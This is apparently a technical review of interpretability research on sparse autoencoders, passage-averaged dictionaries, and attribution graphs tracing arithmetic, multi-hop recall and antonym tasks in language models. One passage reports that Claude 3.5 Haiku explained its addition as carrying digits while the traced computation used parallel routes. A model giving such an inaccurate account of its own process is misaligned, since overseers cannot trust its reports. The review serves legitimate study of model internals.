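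The scores are also a poor guide to the kind of content a dictionary holds. In Bhalla and colleagues' comparison, the Temporal SAE and two ordinary SAEs all scored 0.83 on Gemma-2-2B, even though the Temporal SAE represented subjects much better. But labels can't account for the whole bias, because the clusters and classifiers used feature activity rather than descriptions.

The training text affects which features an SAE learns, as Galichin and colleagues showed by comparing general text with reasoning traces. But more reasoning text doesn't seem to make features independent of words. Half of the training text for Galichin and colleagues' final SAE came from R1's reasoning traces, and Ma and Liang could still activate 77% of its candidate features on the maths dataset and 59% on the general one by inserting tokens. Ma and Liang's average across all their main configurations was 74%. This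 comparison is only rough because the models differ.

The strongest evidence concerns the design of the dictionary. Bhalla and colleagues used the same models, layers and training text for all their SAEs, and changing the loss was enough to bring out subjects. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) argues that such differences are to be expected, because every design assumes something about how a model arranges its concepts and will miss concepts that are arranged differently. An SAE with ReLU assumes that a flat boundary can separate each concept from the rest. TopK assumes that every concept takes up the same number of dimensions, but a model may represent truth along one direction and the days of the week as a circle in two dimensions. If an operation needed more dimensions than a name, TopK would capture it less well, whatever text the SAE was trained on.

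Ma and Liang measured how much of a feature's total activity came from the 30 tokens that activated it most, in every layer of Gemma-3-4B. The share was lower in the middle layers than in the early and late ones. They attribute this difference to early layers processing words and late layers preparing the next token. Features therefore depend on particular words partly because the model's activations in some layers mostly contain information about those words.

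The Temporal SAE showed that the model contained information about topics that ordinary dictionaries represented poorly. Showing the same for operations would require a new dictionary, trained on the same activations, with a feature that stays active when the numbers and wording of a division change but turns off when the operation changes. If several designs failed to produce such a feature while a simple classifier could still identify the operation from the raw activations, the problem would lie in the dictionaries. If the classifier also failed, the more likely explanation would be that the model doesn't represent the operation as a state at that token, and researchers would have to look for it in the computation between layers.

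## Dictionaries trained on passages and tested without cue words

Besides changing the loss, researchers can change the unit a dictionary reconstructs. Yang and colleagues encode whole reasoning steps, and describe the problem with token-level SAEs as a mismatch of granularity, because a change of direction in an argument takes more than one token. *Beyond Token Scale*, a preprint from September 2026, compares dictionaries trained on single tokens with those trained on passages, and tests them on text in which a language model replaced the familiar reasoning words.

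The preprint's backtracking result is the best evidence so far that an SAE feature can detect a reasoning pattern even when the wording changes. But the model only has to read passages that describe changes of plan, without having to backtrack itself.

### What averaging keeps

The researchers cut documents from the Pile into passages of 32 to 512 tokens, which they call chunks. They ran each passage through Qwen3.5-9B-Base, an open base model from Alibaba, and averaged its activations in layer 21. For a passage $C$ with activations $h_t$, the average is

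$$\mu_C = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{t \in C} h_t$$

*Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (Der, Kamath and Thompson, 2026) compares this kind of averaging to a low-pass filter, which keeps the slow changes in a signal and removes the fast ones. Suppose the subject of a 100-token passage adds a vector of length 1 to every activation, while the word "wait" adds a vector of length 10 to a single activation. In the average, the subject's vector still has length 1, but the vector for "wait" has length 0.1.

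Averaging also weakens the signal from a brief operation. If dividing 180 by 3 adds a vector of length 5 to two activations, the vector's strength in the average is also 0.1. Averaging therefore helps with content that lasts. Self-correction may leave such content if the model continues to represent the change of course after the text that describes it, while a division may leave only its result.

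The average doesn't depend on the order of the activations. But each activation depends on the text before it, so two passages with the same words in a different order can have different averages.

### Three targets for one average

Let $A$ and $B$ be neighbouring passages from one document, $z$ the encoder and $D$ the decoder. Apart from a scale factor and a small term that revives inactive features, the first two losses are

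$$L_{\text{Mean}} = \lVert \mu_A - D(z(\mu_A)) \rVert^2 \qquad\qquad L_{\text{Cross}} = \lVert \mu_B - D(z(\mu_A)) \rVert^2$$

Mean-Chunk reconstructs the average activation of the passage it reads. Cross-Chunk predicts the average activation of the neighbouring passage, in both directions. The language model processes the two passages separately, so attention cannot carry information from one to the other.

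Joint-Chunk does both with one code. The whole code $z_A$ rebuilds the passage, and the first half of it, $z_A^{1/2}$, predicts the neighbour:

$$L_{\text{Joint}} = \frac{1}{1+\alpha}\left[\frac{\lVert \mu_A - D_1(z_A) \rVert^2}{b_1} + \alpha\,\frac{\lVert \mu_B - D_2(z_A^{1/2}) \rVert^2}{b_2}\right]$$

Dividing each task's error by the error of a constant guess, $b_1$ or $b_2$, puts the two tasks on the same scale. At the main setting, $\alpha = 0.25$, reconstruction gets 80% of the weight in the loss and prediction gets 20%.

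For comparison, the researchers trained two token-level dictionaries. One was a Temporal SAE, which encourages some of its features to stay similar between neighbouring tokens. The other was an ordinary SAE with BatchTopK, a version of TopK that fixes the average number of active features over a batch instead of the number at each token. All five dictionaries have 65,536 entries, a budget of 128 active features per input and the same billion tokens of training text.

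Both kinds of SAE were trained on the same billion tokens, but the token-level SAEs had a billion activations to reconstruct, while the passage-level SAEs had only about five million averages. A passage-level SAE also has to describe a whole passage with about 128 features, while a token-level SAE can use that many at every token. Differences between the dictionaries could come from any of these changes, although all of them follow from the choice to train on passages or tokens.

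### A random sample of features

*Beyond Token Scale* uses a random sample of 1,000 features from each dictionary. For each feature, a language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, judges ten passages from different documents that strongly activate the feature. A feature passes if one coherent meaning or function explains at least six of the ten passages and no surface rule is enough to explain the pattern.

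In the Mean-Chunk dictionary, 34.8% of the sampled features passed, compared with 17.2% for BatchTopK. With 1,000 features in each sample, this gap is too large to be due to chance. The Temporal SAE did no better than BatchTopK, at 16.8%. Only a fifth of its features are trained to carry high-level content, so most of those sampled would have come from the rest.

The test uses an unusual definition of low-level features, which covers named entities as well as exact words, fixed phrases, punctuation and markup. A feature for the Golden Gate Bridge would therefore normally fail, although critics of reasoning features say SAEs capture such entities well. Features for immunology or a promotional tone could pass. So at most 34.8% of the sampled features could represent reasoning under this test, and subjects and styles probably account for much of that share.

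The remaining features are also a mixture, since a feature could fail because a surface rule explained it or because the judge found no rule. The judge did not see activation values, which may have put token-level features at a disadvantage, because it is harder to work out what a feature detects from a long passage than from the word that activated it.

### Removing the cues, then the reasoning

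For the reasoning test, the researchers defined five relations that a passage can express:

| Relation | What the passage has to contain |
|---|---|
| Causal mechanism | How a cause produces an outcome |
| Planning | Actions organised towards a goal |
| Backtracking | An earlier choice revised after an obstacle or new information |
| Conditional assumption | The consequences of an assumption |
| Induction | A pattern extended across examples |

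DeepSeek V4 Pro, a larger model from the same family, wrote 500 passages of roughly 280 to 420 words for each relation. The researchers instructed it to vary the subjects and to use cue words in only some passages. They used 400 passages per relation to choose features and kept the other 100 for testing.

From each dictionary they picked one feature per relation. If $p_c(f)$ is the share of passages with relation $c$ that activate feature $f$, they looked for the largest value of

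$$p_c(f) - \max\Big\{p_{\text{Pile}}(f),\ \max_{r \neq c} p_r(f)\Big\}$$

A feature that fires on 80% of backtracking passages, 30% of planning passages and 10% of Pile documents would score 0.5 (0.8 minus 0.3). Subtracting the highest rate on the other relations improves on selecting against the Pile alone, because it penalises features that respond to reasoning prose in general. The researchers then set a cutoff for each feature so that no more than 5% of 208 Pile documents exceeded it.

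DeepSeek V4 Pro rewrote each test passage twice. The cue-free version keeps the relation and the broad subject but replaces the wording, the names and every listed cue. The cue-only version keeps the subject, the setting and certain trigger words but drops the relation. A much shortened, invented example shows the idea:

- Original: The hikers meant to cross the ridge. "Wait," said Ana when she saw the storm, and they took the valley path.
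- Cue-free: Clouds closed over the summit. Tom's group left the marked route and followed the river down.
- Cue-only: "Wait for me on the ridge," said Ana, and the hikers ate their lunch in the sun.

Both kinds of edit have precedents in Ma and Liang's work, but here each passage has one counterpart of each kind, and both are complete, natural texts.

Across the five relations, the Temporal SAE recognised the most passages in their original form, but the order changed when the cue words were removed. Mean-Chunk's backtracking feature recognised 66 of the 100 cue-free passages, while the two token-level features each recognised fewer than five. The cutoff allowed up to 5% of Pile documents through, so the token-level features did no better on reworded backtracking than they might have on unrelated text.

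The researchers highlight the result for backtracking. For all five relations together, they report a generalisation score, which is the average of the share of cue-free passages that a feature recognises and the share of cue-only passages that it rejects. A feature that never fired would score 50%, because it would miss every cue-free passage but reject every cue-only one. Subtracting 50 from the score and doubling the result gives a more useful number, the difference between how often the features fire on cue-free and on cue-only passages.

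| Dictionary | Generalisation score | Cue-free minus cue-only |
|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 46.6% | −7 points |
| Temporal SAE | 25.9% | −48 points |
| Joint-Chunk, three higher values of $\alpha$ | 59.2% to 64.0% | +18 to +28 points |

The Temporal SAE's features fired far more often on the trigger words without the reasoning than on the reasoning without the trigger words, so its lead on unaltered text seems to come mostly from wording. Joint-Chunk's features fired more often on the reasoning without the trigger words, but a difference of 18 to 28 points is modest for features that are supposed to represent the relation itself.

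### Which explanations the rewrites exclude

The rewrites control for subject matter fairly well. Both versions keep the broad subject of the original, so a feature that only recognised hiking would fire on both. Without this control, topic features would be the obvious explanation for Mean-Chunk's success, because averaging favours them.

The researchers chose which words to keep in the cue-only version by looking up those that had activated the BatchTopK and Temporal features, and they removed the same words from the cue-free version. The test therefore controls for wording unevenly. It removes words known to activate the two token-level features, but the researchers did not try to find and remove whatever Mean-Chunk's feature relies on. They acknowledge that they built the test around the token-level baselines, and they defend this on practical grounds, because someone searching for examples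 of reasoning does not want to miss those without words such as "wait" or "step".

An equally hard test for Mean-Chunk would start by listing what each feature's strongest passages have in common. A backtracking feature, for instance, might respond to setbacks, because an obstacle usually comes before a change of plan. The cue-only version discards the original's events, so it would normally remove the setback along with the revision. A better control would keep the storm but have the hikers cross the ridge anyway, and a second would have them change their route on a whim in perfect weather.

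The researchers also selected each feature using passages that often contained cues, which could easily have favoured token-level features for those cues. Another feature in the same dictionary might have done worse on the original passages but better on the cue-free ones. The figure of under 5% therefore applies only to the selected features, not to everything the dictionary could recognise.

Part of the gap could come from whether the threshold is applied before or after averaging. A token-level SAE applies its threshold at each token, so weak signs of a change of plan are removed before they can add up. Mean-Chunk averages over the passage first, so weak signs can accumulate before it applies the threshold. A simple classifier trained on the averaged activations, without any SAE, would show how much of the success comes from averaging and how much from the learned dictionary.

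To check one part of the scoring, the researchers combined the token-level codes over stretches of 128 tokens, as the passage-level method does, and set new cutoffs. The share of original backtracking passages that BatchTopK's feature recognised then fell by 31 percentage points, while the share of cue-only passages it rejected rose by 24. How vulnerable a token-level feature looks to stray cue words therefore depends partly on how researchers combine its activity across tokens into one decision. The Temporal SAE's results changed by at most five points.

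Chance is unlikely to explain the backtracking result, since the counts were 66 and fewer than 5 out of 100. But the comparison uses only one chosen feature per dictionary, in one layer of one model. A single language model also wrote both the originals and the rewrites, so both could share its habits in telling stories about changed plans.

Mean-Chunk's feature would still not satisfy a strict definition, because it missed a third of the cue-free passages. Ma and Liang's search looked for three failed paraphrases, which a feature with this failure rate would easily have produced. Their thresholds were different, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a pass-or-fail test can hide a large difference between a feature that responds to the relation most of the time and one that responds only to a word.

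### Reading about a change of plan

A model processing a story about hikers who turn back needs to represent that the second route replaced the first, which helps it predict what comes next, but it does not have to change a plan of its own. A feature for this change describes the content of the story, much as a topic does, although "a plan that changed" is more abstract than "hiking".

The hybrid experiments of Venhoff and colleagues suggest that base models can already carry out many reasoning steps, so a base model is a reasonable place to look for operations. But a base model processing ordinary text rarely has to correct its own work. A more relevant test would use a reasoning model that has written "so 50 km/h" and is about to replace it. If Mean-Chunk's backtracking feature became active there, and also when the model dropped an approach without saying so in the text, the feature would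 apply to the model's own behaviour as well as to stories.

A passage average combines the mistaken result, the check and the correction, so it cannot show whether the feature became active before the model changed course or only after the text recorded the change. Researchers could use shorter passages that end just before the correction, but averaging would then remove less of the variation between tokens.

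An intervention could be more informative than another recognition test. *Beyond Token Scale* includes a steering test in which Mean-Chunk's features scored highest, but it covers 1,000 features of all kinds in each dictionary. The researchers added each feature's direction at several strengths and kept its best score, based on a judge's ratings of how far the new text moved towards the feature's label and how coherent it remained. The continuations were at most 32 tokens long, enough to show a change of subject or tone but hardly enough for a model to try an approach, fail and switch to another.

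### What a neighbouring passage rewards

Cross-Chunk moves furthest from individual words, but its target encourages it to represent subject matter. Knowing that the text is schoolbook arithmetic about travel helps predict the passage after the train problem much more than knowing that the first passage divided 180 by 3, unless the second passage uses the result, 60.

To measure how much neighbouring passages share, the researchers used a small network with no sparsity limit to predict one passage's average from its neighbour's. The network explained about 68% of the variance. It never saw the passage it was predicting, so the shared part must consist largely of things that continue through a document, such as its subject, language and format. Mean-Chunk has to reconstruct both this shared part and the remaining third of the variance, where content specific to one passage would lie.

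Cross-Chunk does best on tasks where the shared part is useful. One task was to find, among 749 candidates, a passage from the same document that had few words in common with the first. Cross-Chunk ranked the correct passage in its top five 77.0% of the time, compared with 64.1% for the Temporal SAE. Cross-Chunk also led at assigning scientific papers to their fields, with 82.9% accuracy on papers from later years. These are advantages for search and classification, but good topic features, such as one for economics, would produce them without any feature for reasoning.

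Joint-Chunk allows a more direct comparison because $\alpha$ controls how much the neighbour counts. With larger values, the features detected a smaller share of the original reasoning passages, while retrieval and classification changed less. Training a dictionary to represent what passages share therefore seems to make it lose some information about the reasoning in a particular passage.

### Averages over a dialogue turn

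Der and colleagues trained a pooled SAE on chatbot conversations, averaging Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct's activations over each complete assistant turn. They observe that concept features in token-level SAEs commonly fire at scattered positions rather than on neighbouring tokens.

They give no count of how common this is, but it matters for reasoning behaviours. A feature for doubt might fire at five places in a 100-token solution and nowhere between them. The Temporal SAE's smoothness term would penalise each jump. Averaging over the solution combines the five activations, so a strength of 8 at each gives an average of 0.4, four times the average from a single activation of 10 on "wait".

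Der and colleagues compared the resulting features with token-level ones, which they combined over the turn by summing their activity or taking the highest value. In one test, a language model had to pick which of ten turns matched a list of feature labels. In two others, the model judged which list best covered a summary of the turn. The last test compared the labels with the summary using vectors that represent the meaning of each phrase.

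| Measure | Turn-averaged | Token-level, summed | Token-level, highest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched to the right turn | 73.9% | 87.0% | 95.0% |
| Comparisons of coverage won | 87.9% | 60.2% | 67.0% |
| Average rank among five lists | 2.03 | 2.36 | 2.47 |
| Similarity to the summary | 0.663 | 0.647 | 0.617 |

Token-level features are better at picking out a turn, because a rare word identifies it, while turn-averaged features give a fuller description. How much fuller is uncertain. When Der and colleagues checked their judges, turn-averaged features won from 49% of comparisons, which is chance, to 83%, depending on which model judged and whether it was given the start of its answer. "Fuller" is also limited to what the summary covers. Its 24 fields include subject, tone, certainty and intent, but none records which inference or calculation the turn contains.

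One of their examples comes closer to reasoning. An assistant states that the highest number below 100 without the digit 9 is 95, when the correct answer is 88. The turn-averaged SAE had an active feature labeled "Incorrect answers to digit-exclusion number puzzles", while the token-level features concerned only digits and numbers. Der and colleagues take this as recognition of the error. If they are right, the feature would be important, because a model needs some sign that an answer is wrong before it can correct it.

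The feature may respond only to the puzzle, however. Chatbots often get such puzzles wrong, so even a puzzle feature's strongest examples would contain mostly wrong answers, and its model-written label would reflect those errors. Changing 95 to 88 would test this, since the feature should stay active only if it responds to the puzzle rather than the error. A second feature makes it somewhat more plausible that errors are being detected, because it also fires on the claim that 119 is the largest prime below 100. Der and colleagues chose these examples by hand for their contrast.

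A turn-averaged dictionary is of little use for finding the token at which something happens. On a scale where 1 is as bad as guessing zero every time, its error was 0.10 on averages but 1.80 on single tokens. Der and colleagues therefore also trained a nested SAE, in which half of the entries have to rebuild the average $\bar{x}$ while all of them together rebuild each token's activation $x_t$:

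$$L = \sum_t \lVert x_t - \hat{x}_t \rVert^2 + \alpha\, \lVert \bar{x} - \hat{x}_{\text{inner}} \rVert^2$$

With $\alpha = 1$, its errors were 0.12 on averages and 0.17 on tokens, close to those of the two specialised dictionaries. In principle, an inner entry could mark a turn as a worked calculation while an outer entry marked the two tokens where the model divides. Checking this would require testing the outer entries with the division edits from the train example, which change the numbers, the wording and the operation.

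## Features inside traced computations

A feature can be active during a computation, such as a division, without contributing to it. To show that a feature takes part, researchers have to trace what activates it and what it changes downstream. They have done this mainly for short problems that a model solves without writing out steps, such as adding two numbers or naming a state's capital. In these cases, a few features carry out part of an operation, while many others represent numbers, places and names that serve as inputs or intermediate results.

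### From transcoders to attribution graphs

A transcoder predicts an MLP's output from its input, so each transcoder feature is a rule that adds a particular direction to the output when a particular pattern appears in the input.

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used a cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature at one layer can add to the MLP output of that layer and all later ones. If $x^\ell$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$, $a^\ell$ lists the feature activities there and $\hat{y}^\ell$ is the predicted MLP output, then

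$$a^\ell = \mathrm{JumpReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\, x^\ell), \qquad \hat{y}^\ell = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

JumpReLU sets values below a threshold to zero and leaves the others unchanged. Training minimizes the prediction error, summed over layers, plus a sparsity penalty. The largest version for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, with about 235 active per token.

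The researchers then built an attribution graph, which shows how active features contributed to one output token on one prompt:

1. They replace each MLP's output with the transcoder's prediction, plus an error term that makes up the difference. They hold the attention patterns (how much each position draws on earlier ones) at their values from the original run, along with the model's normalisation factors. On this prompt, the result matches the original model's output exactly.
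2. They create a node for each prompt token, active feature, error term and likely output token.
3. They compute an edge from each source $s$ to each later target $t$ as $A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$, the source's activity times the strength of the connection.
4. They remove nodes and edges with little influence on the output. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and costs about 20% of the explained behaviour.
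5. They group features with similar roles by hand into "supernodes".

With attention held fixed, a target feature's value before its threshold is the sum of its incoming edges. Suppose features for "ends in 6" and "ends in 9" each have an activity of 2 and a connection of 0.3 to a target with a threshold of 1. Each contributes 0.6, so neither can activate the target alone, but together they contribute 1.2 and activate it. The target then represents the combination of the two endings, which neither input feature represents by itself.

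The graph describes the replacement model. To test whether the original model works the same way, the researchers suppress or strengthen features in it and compare the effects with the graph's predictions.

### Adding 36 and 59

One of their examples is the prompt "calc: 36+59=", which Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with 95. For each feature, they plotted its activity on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. The plot describes the feature's behaviour completely within this domain.

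The model works on the size of the answer and its last digit in parallel. The features fall into several types:

| Feature | Active when | Role |
|---|---|---|
| "36", "ends in 9" | An operand has this value or last digit | Holds an input |
| "Add something ending in 9", "add something near 57" | One operand fits | Holds an input to the addition |
| "6 + 9", "near 36 + near 60" | Both operands fit | Carries out part of the step |
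| "Sum ends in 5", "sum near 92" | The total fits | Holds a partial result |
| "Sum ends in 95" | The last two digits of the total are 95 | Holds the result and helps select the output |

The two routes are enough to fix the answer, because 95 is the only number ending in 5 that lies within five of 92.

Ameisen and colleagues call features such as "6 + 9" lookup-table features, since they link a pair of inputs to a property of the sum. They also explain why the model needs this intermediate step. If a feature receives separate contributions from the two operands, its value before the threshold is $h(x,y) = u(x) + v(y)$, apart from a constant. It follows that

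$$h(1,4) + h(2,3) = h(1,3) + h(2,4)$$

No feature can compute a sum directly from separate inputs. A feature for "the sum is 5" should be active on both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, but then it would also have to be active on 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, whose sums are 4 and 6. Instead, a feature can detect one particular pair, and later features can combine all the pairs that have the same total.

If an operation is defined as a step that produces new information, the "6 + 9" feature is part of one. It responds to a combination of two digits and favours a 5, which neither digit supplies alone. However, it covers only one entry in an addition table. A full table for last digits has 55 pairs, ignoring order, so someone looking for a single feature that represents addition could easily miss a mechanism made of many narrow features.

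*Circuit Tracing* suppressed parts of this mechanism by setting features to the negative of their normal activity. Suppressing the features for the 6 in 36 weakened those for "6 + 9" and "sum ends in 5", while those for the approximate size mostly stayed active. The model answered 98, as if it had added 9 and 9 in the last place. If suppressing the 9 had worked the same way, the model would have added 6 and 6 and answered 92, but it answered 91. The paper warns against relying too heavily on the exact numbers. The evidence for two separate routes is much stronger than the evidence for any simple rule that explains the wrong answers.

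The pattern also appears in connections that don't depend on the prompt. Features that promote numbers ending in 5 receive input from "6 + 9", "7 + 8" and similar features. At least in this narrow domain, the evidence begins to show how the model gets from one state to another, as well as which states it represents. The same analysis is much harder across ordinary text, because millions of features have some connection with each other and many strong connections link features that are never active together.

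### The same feature in a list of citations

If the "6 + 9" feature represents part of an operation, it should also be active when a text requires this addition without writing it as a sum. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), a companion to *Circuit Tracing*, describes several such cases. In one, a table of astronomical observations included a period that started at minute 6, and earlier periods had lasted 38 or 39 minutes. The feature was active where the model predicted that the period would end at minute 45.

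In another case, the model predicted the publication year in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so volume 36 appeared in 1995 (1959 + 36). The graph for this prediction contained five recognisable features from the simple arithmetic problem, along with features for journals founded around 1960 and in years ending in 0. When the researchers replaced the "6 + 9" feature with one for "9 + 9", the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998.

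This is unusually good evidence that the feature captures an operation. A plus sign, a word for addition or the topic of arithmetic cannot explain why it is active in a list of references, and the intervention changed the last digit as the addition table predicts. The feature would probably still fail Ma and Liang's criteria, because a bibliography doesn't count as reasoning text.

A feature's effect also depends on the rest of the expression. For "(4 + 5) * 3", Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answers 27. The graph contains features for 4 + 5 that promote "9" as an output by default, but they also contribute to the later multiplication when other features indicate that the expression continues. Lindsey and colleagues think this suggests how a model reuses an intermediate result. A list of the tokens a feature promotes would therefore not show that the feature can also help calculate a different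 answer.

When asked how it got 95, the model wrote that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. The graph for the one-word answer contained the same parallel routes as before, with no sign of this procedure. A chain of thought that describes carrying a digit is therefore weak evidence that the model performed that operation when it produced the answer.

### From Dallas to Austin

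Lindsey and colleagues also traced the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which requires the model to get from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin.

| Feature group | Role |
|---|---|
| Dallas | Holds an input |
| Capital | Specifies which fact the question asks for |
| Texas | Holds an intermediate result |
| Say a capital | Selects the kind of output |
| Say Austin | Selects the output |

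Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but left "say a capital" largely unchanged, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing "say a capital" led to completions that were not capitals. Suppressing the Texas features and activating features for California, found using a prompt about Oakland, led the model to answer "Sacramento".

Ablations in Claude 3 Sonnet identified California as a step towards Sacramento. Replacing one intermediate result with another is a more exact test, because a general disruption would be unlikely to produce the capital of the substituted state. Similar swaps worked with places that are not US states, although some required stronger interventions.

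The swap is evidence that features representing entities play a causal role. None of the feature groups represents a general procedure for finding the state that contains a city. The model carries out that step through the connections between the Dallas and Texas features, and the features for capitals specify which fact about Texas to retrieve. The graph also contains a direct route from Dallas to Austin, so the model combines two-step reasoning with a shortcut.

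A feature labeled as a concept can hold an intermediate conclusion in the model's reasoning. Lindsey and colleagues gave the model a pregnant patient's symptoms and asked which other symptom to check. Features for preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, became active although the prompt did not contain the word, and the model suggested asking about visual disturbances. When the researchers suppressed these features, the model instead suggested decreased appetite, which fits the other diagnosis it had represented.

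### Features that select an operation

Another experiment came closer to separating an operation from its input. Lindsey and colleagues asked the model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. The graphs contained one group of features for finding an antonym, another for the size meaning of "small", and a third for the language of the answer. When the researchers replaced the antonym features with features taken from a request for a synonym, the model gave a suitable synonym in each language. Replacing the size features with features for the temperature meaning of "hot" made it give the opposite of "hot".

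This is good evidence that the antonym features determine which relation the model applies, whatever the word or language. But the synonym features had to be about four times as active as normal before the swap took effect, and the researchers used six times the normal activity. The antonym features also seem to influence the answer by changing which tokens the attention heads attend to, an effect the graph cannot represent. The antonym features select the operation, and other parts of the model carry out at least some of it.

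*Scaling Sparse Feature Circuits For Studying In-Context Learning* (Kharlapenko, Shabalin and colleagues, 2025) found features with a similar role in Google's Gemma-1 2B. In prompts such as "hot → cold, big → small, fast →", the model has to infer the task from the examples. Averaging the activations at the arrows gives a task vector. Adding this vector to a prompt without examples makes the model perform the task.

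Putting a task vector through an SAE produced more than ten active features on average, most of them irrelevant. The SAE had learned from single activations, and the average of many was unlike its training data. Kharlapenko and colleagues therefore started from the SAE's feature weights $\theta$ and adjusted them to minimise

$$L = L_{\text{task}}(\theta) + \lambda \lVert \theta \rVert_1$$

The loss combines the model's error on prompts without examples, when steered with the rebuilt vector, and a penalty for using many features. Minimising it removed about 70% of the active features while keeping the vector's effect. Some of the remaining features were what the researchers call task-execution features.

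They then searched for features that contribute to these and found task-detection features, which are active earlier in the prompt. The table shows where each type is active, averaged over tasks.

| Token | Task-execution features | Task-detection features |
|---|---|---|
| Input, such as "hot" | 3.2% | 3.2% |
| Arrow | 89.8% | 0.0% |
| Output, such as "cold" | 6.5% | 96.8% |
| Line break | 0.5% | 0.0% |

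The execution feature for antonyms is also active in ordinary text that doesn't include the word "opposite", for instance on "and" in "hot and cold", just before the second word completes the pair. The feature cannot contain the answer, because it applies to both "hot" and "fast", which have different antonyms. It would be useful to know whether it is also active on "and" in "salt and pepper", a familiar pair that aren't antonyms.

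Steering with a single execution feature usually improved one task and had little effect on unrelated ones. The method had selected each feature for reducing error on its own task, so that improvement is unsurprising. The lack of effect on unrelated tasks is more informative, since a general boost to performance would have improved those too. Related tasks did overlap, with several translation tasks sharing one execution feature and needing another to specify the language.

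"Execution" may be too strong a name for these features. An antonym feature on the arrow after "fast" indicates that an opposite should follow, but later layers still have to combine this with "fast" to get "slow". The feature has the same role as the antonym group in Claude 3.5 Haiku, and probably as the feature for functions that add in Claude 3 Sonnet.

The detection features may have simpler meanings outside these prompts. One is active on the names of countries in news reports, and another on verb forms such as "doing", so they look like ordinary features for a category of entity and a grammatical form. In a list of examples where every answer is a country, the country feature gives the model evidence about the task, so it serves as a detector in that computation even if it only means "country".

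To test the connection, the researchers removed the detection features' directions and measured the activity of the execution features. They kept attention patterns fixed, so the removal could only act through the information that attention carries and through the MLPs. The corresponding execution features became much less active for most tasks. The connection was unusually weak for two tasks, naming a person's profession and turning a present-tense verb into its "-ing" form.

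A wider test measured how much of the model's performance a set of features preserves:

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Here $m$ is the performance measure, $C$ the selected circuit, $M$ the complete model and $\varnothing$ the model with none of the circuit's candidate components. Circuits of 500 nodes averaged 0.6. The search covered only the model's later layers, and even there a large part of the effect lay outside the selected nodes. A pair of detection and execution features is therefore part of the mechanism but leaves much of it unexplained.

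### Comparing names in attention heads

In some computations, attention performs the steps that are most like an operation. In a standard example, GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model, completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to" with "Mary". Wang and colleagues traced this behaviour in 2022. Some attention heads detect that "John" occurs twice, others pass on its identity and position, and a final group copies the name that occurs only once to the output.

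Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, used this known mechanism to evaluate SAEs. They described each sentence by three attributes: the recipient's name, the repeated name, and which of the two comes first. For each value of an attribute, they computed a direction from average activations, for example

$$u_{\text{recipient = Mary}} = \text{mean activation when the recipient is Mary} - \text{mean activation overall}$$

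Subtracting one name's direction and adding another's should make the model treat the sentence as if it contained the second name. The paper compared these edits with edits that removed one SAE feature and added another.

SAEs trained on sentences of this type reconstructed the activations well enough for the model to do the task. For editing, the standard SAE design was markedly worse than the averaged directions, but TopK and another newer design were competitive with them. SAEs trained on general web text were worse at both editing and preserving the information the task needs. This is another sign that an SAE's training data affects whether it has useful features for a specialised task.

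The features represent names and positions, while the attention heads compare names and move them. This is because an attention score depends on the product of two vectors, one from each position. A feature at one position can represent "John", but whether that name matches an earlier one depends on both positions.

A feature can still represent the result of the comparison. A model can compute whether the recipient's name came first only after it has identified the repeated name, so a feature for this order at later positions represents something the model has inferred. Makelov and colleagues also broke down attention scores into interactions between pairs of their averaged directions. Most interactions were close to zero, and the rest matched the known mechanism. Directions for names can therefore help explain the comparison even though none of them represents it.

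The study leaves open whether SAEs have features for the comparison. Makelov and colleagues chose the three attributes in advance, and every sentence contains a repeated name. A feature for "a name has occurred twice" would be active in all of them, so subtracting the overall average would remove it. Finding it would require similar sentences in which no name occurs twice.

### Training dictionaries for sparse connections

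Ordinary SAEs keep the number of active features small but do nothing to keep the connections between them simple. If an output feature depends on thousands of input features, naming each one doesn't explain the computation. Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, therefore trained two SAEs together, one on an MLP's input $x$ and one on its output $y$. The loss also penalises connections between their features:

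$$L = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lVert y - \hat{y} \rVert^2 + \frac{\lambda}{k^2} \sum_{i,j} \lvert J_{ij} \rvert$$

The Jacobian entry $J_{ij}$ measures how much output feature $i$ changes when input feature $j$ changes slightly. Each SAE keeps only $k$ features per token, so at most $k^2$ entries matter. With $k = 32$ and two dictionaries of 32,000 features, that is 1,024 entries out of about a billion, which makes training practical. Training took about twice as long as it does for a single ordinary SAE.

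For example, suppose an MLP turns inputs $s_1$ and $s_2$ into the vector $(s_1 + s_2,\ s_1 - s_2)$. If the output features are the two coordinates, each depends on both inputs, and the absolute values of the four Jacobian entries add up to 4. If the output features point along the diagonals instead, one becomes $1.41\,s_1$ and the other $1.41\,s_2$, for a total of 2.8. Both pairs of features can represent the output, but the new penalty term favours the second.

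The example also shows that a preference for few connections might hide a combination that matters to later layers. The first description contains an addition and a subtraction, while in the second the MLP just passes on each input. But the preference cannot remove every combination. If an output depends on two inputs being present together, as with 6 and 9, changing only the output features cannot make it depend on just one of them.

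On Pythia-410m, Farnik and colleagues found far fewer large connections than with ordinary SAEs, with slightly worse reconstruction. Automatic labels scored about as well. Connections were also sparser in trained models than in copies with random weights, and the new loss had a larger effect in the trained models. Earlier work had found that labels for ordinary SAE features score about equally well on trained and random models, so sparse connections seem to depend more on what a model has learned than label scores do.

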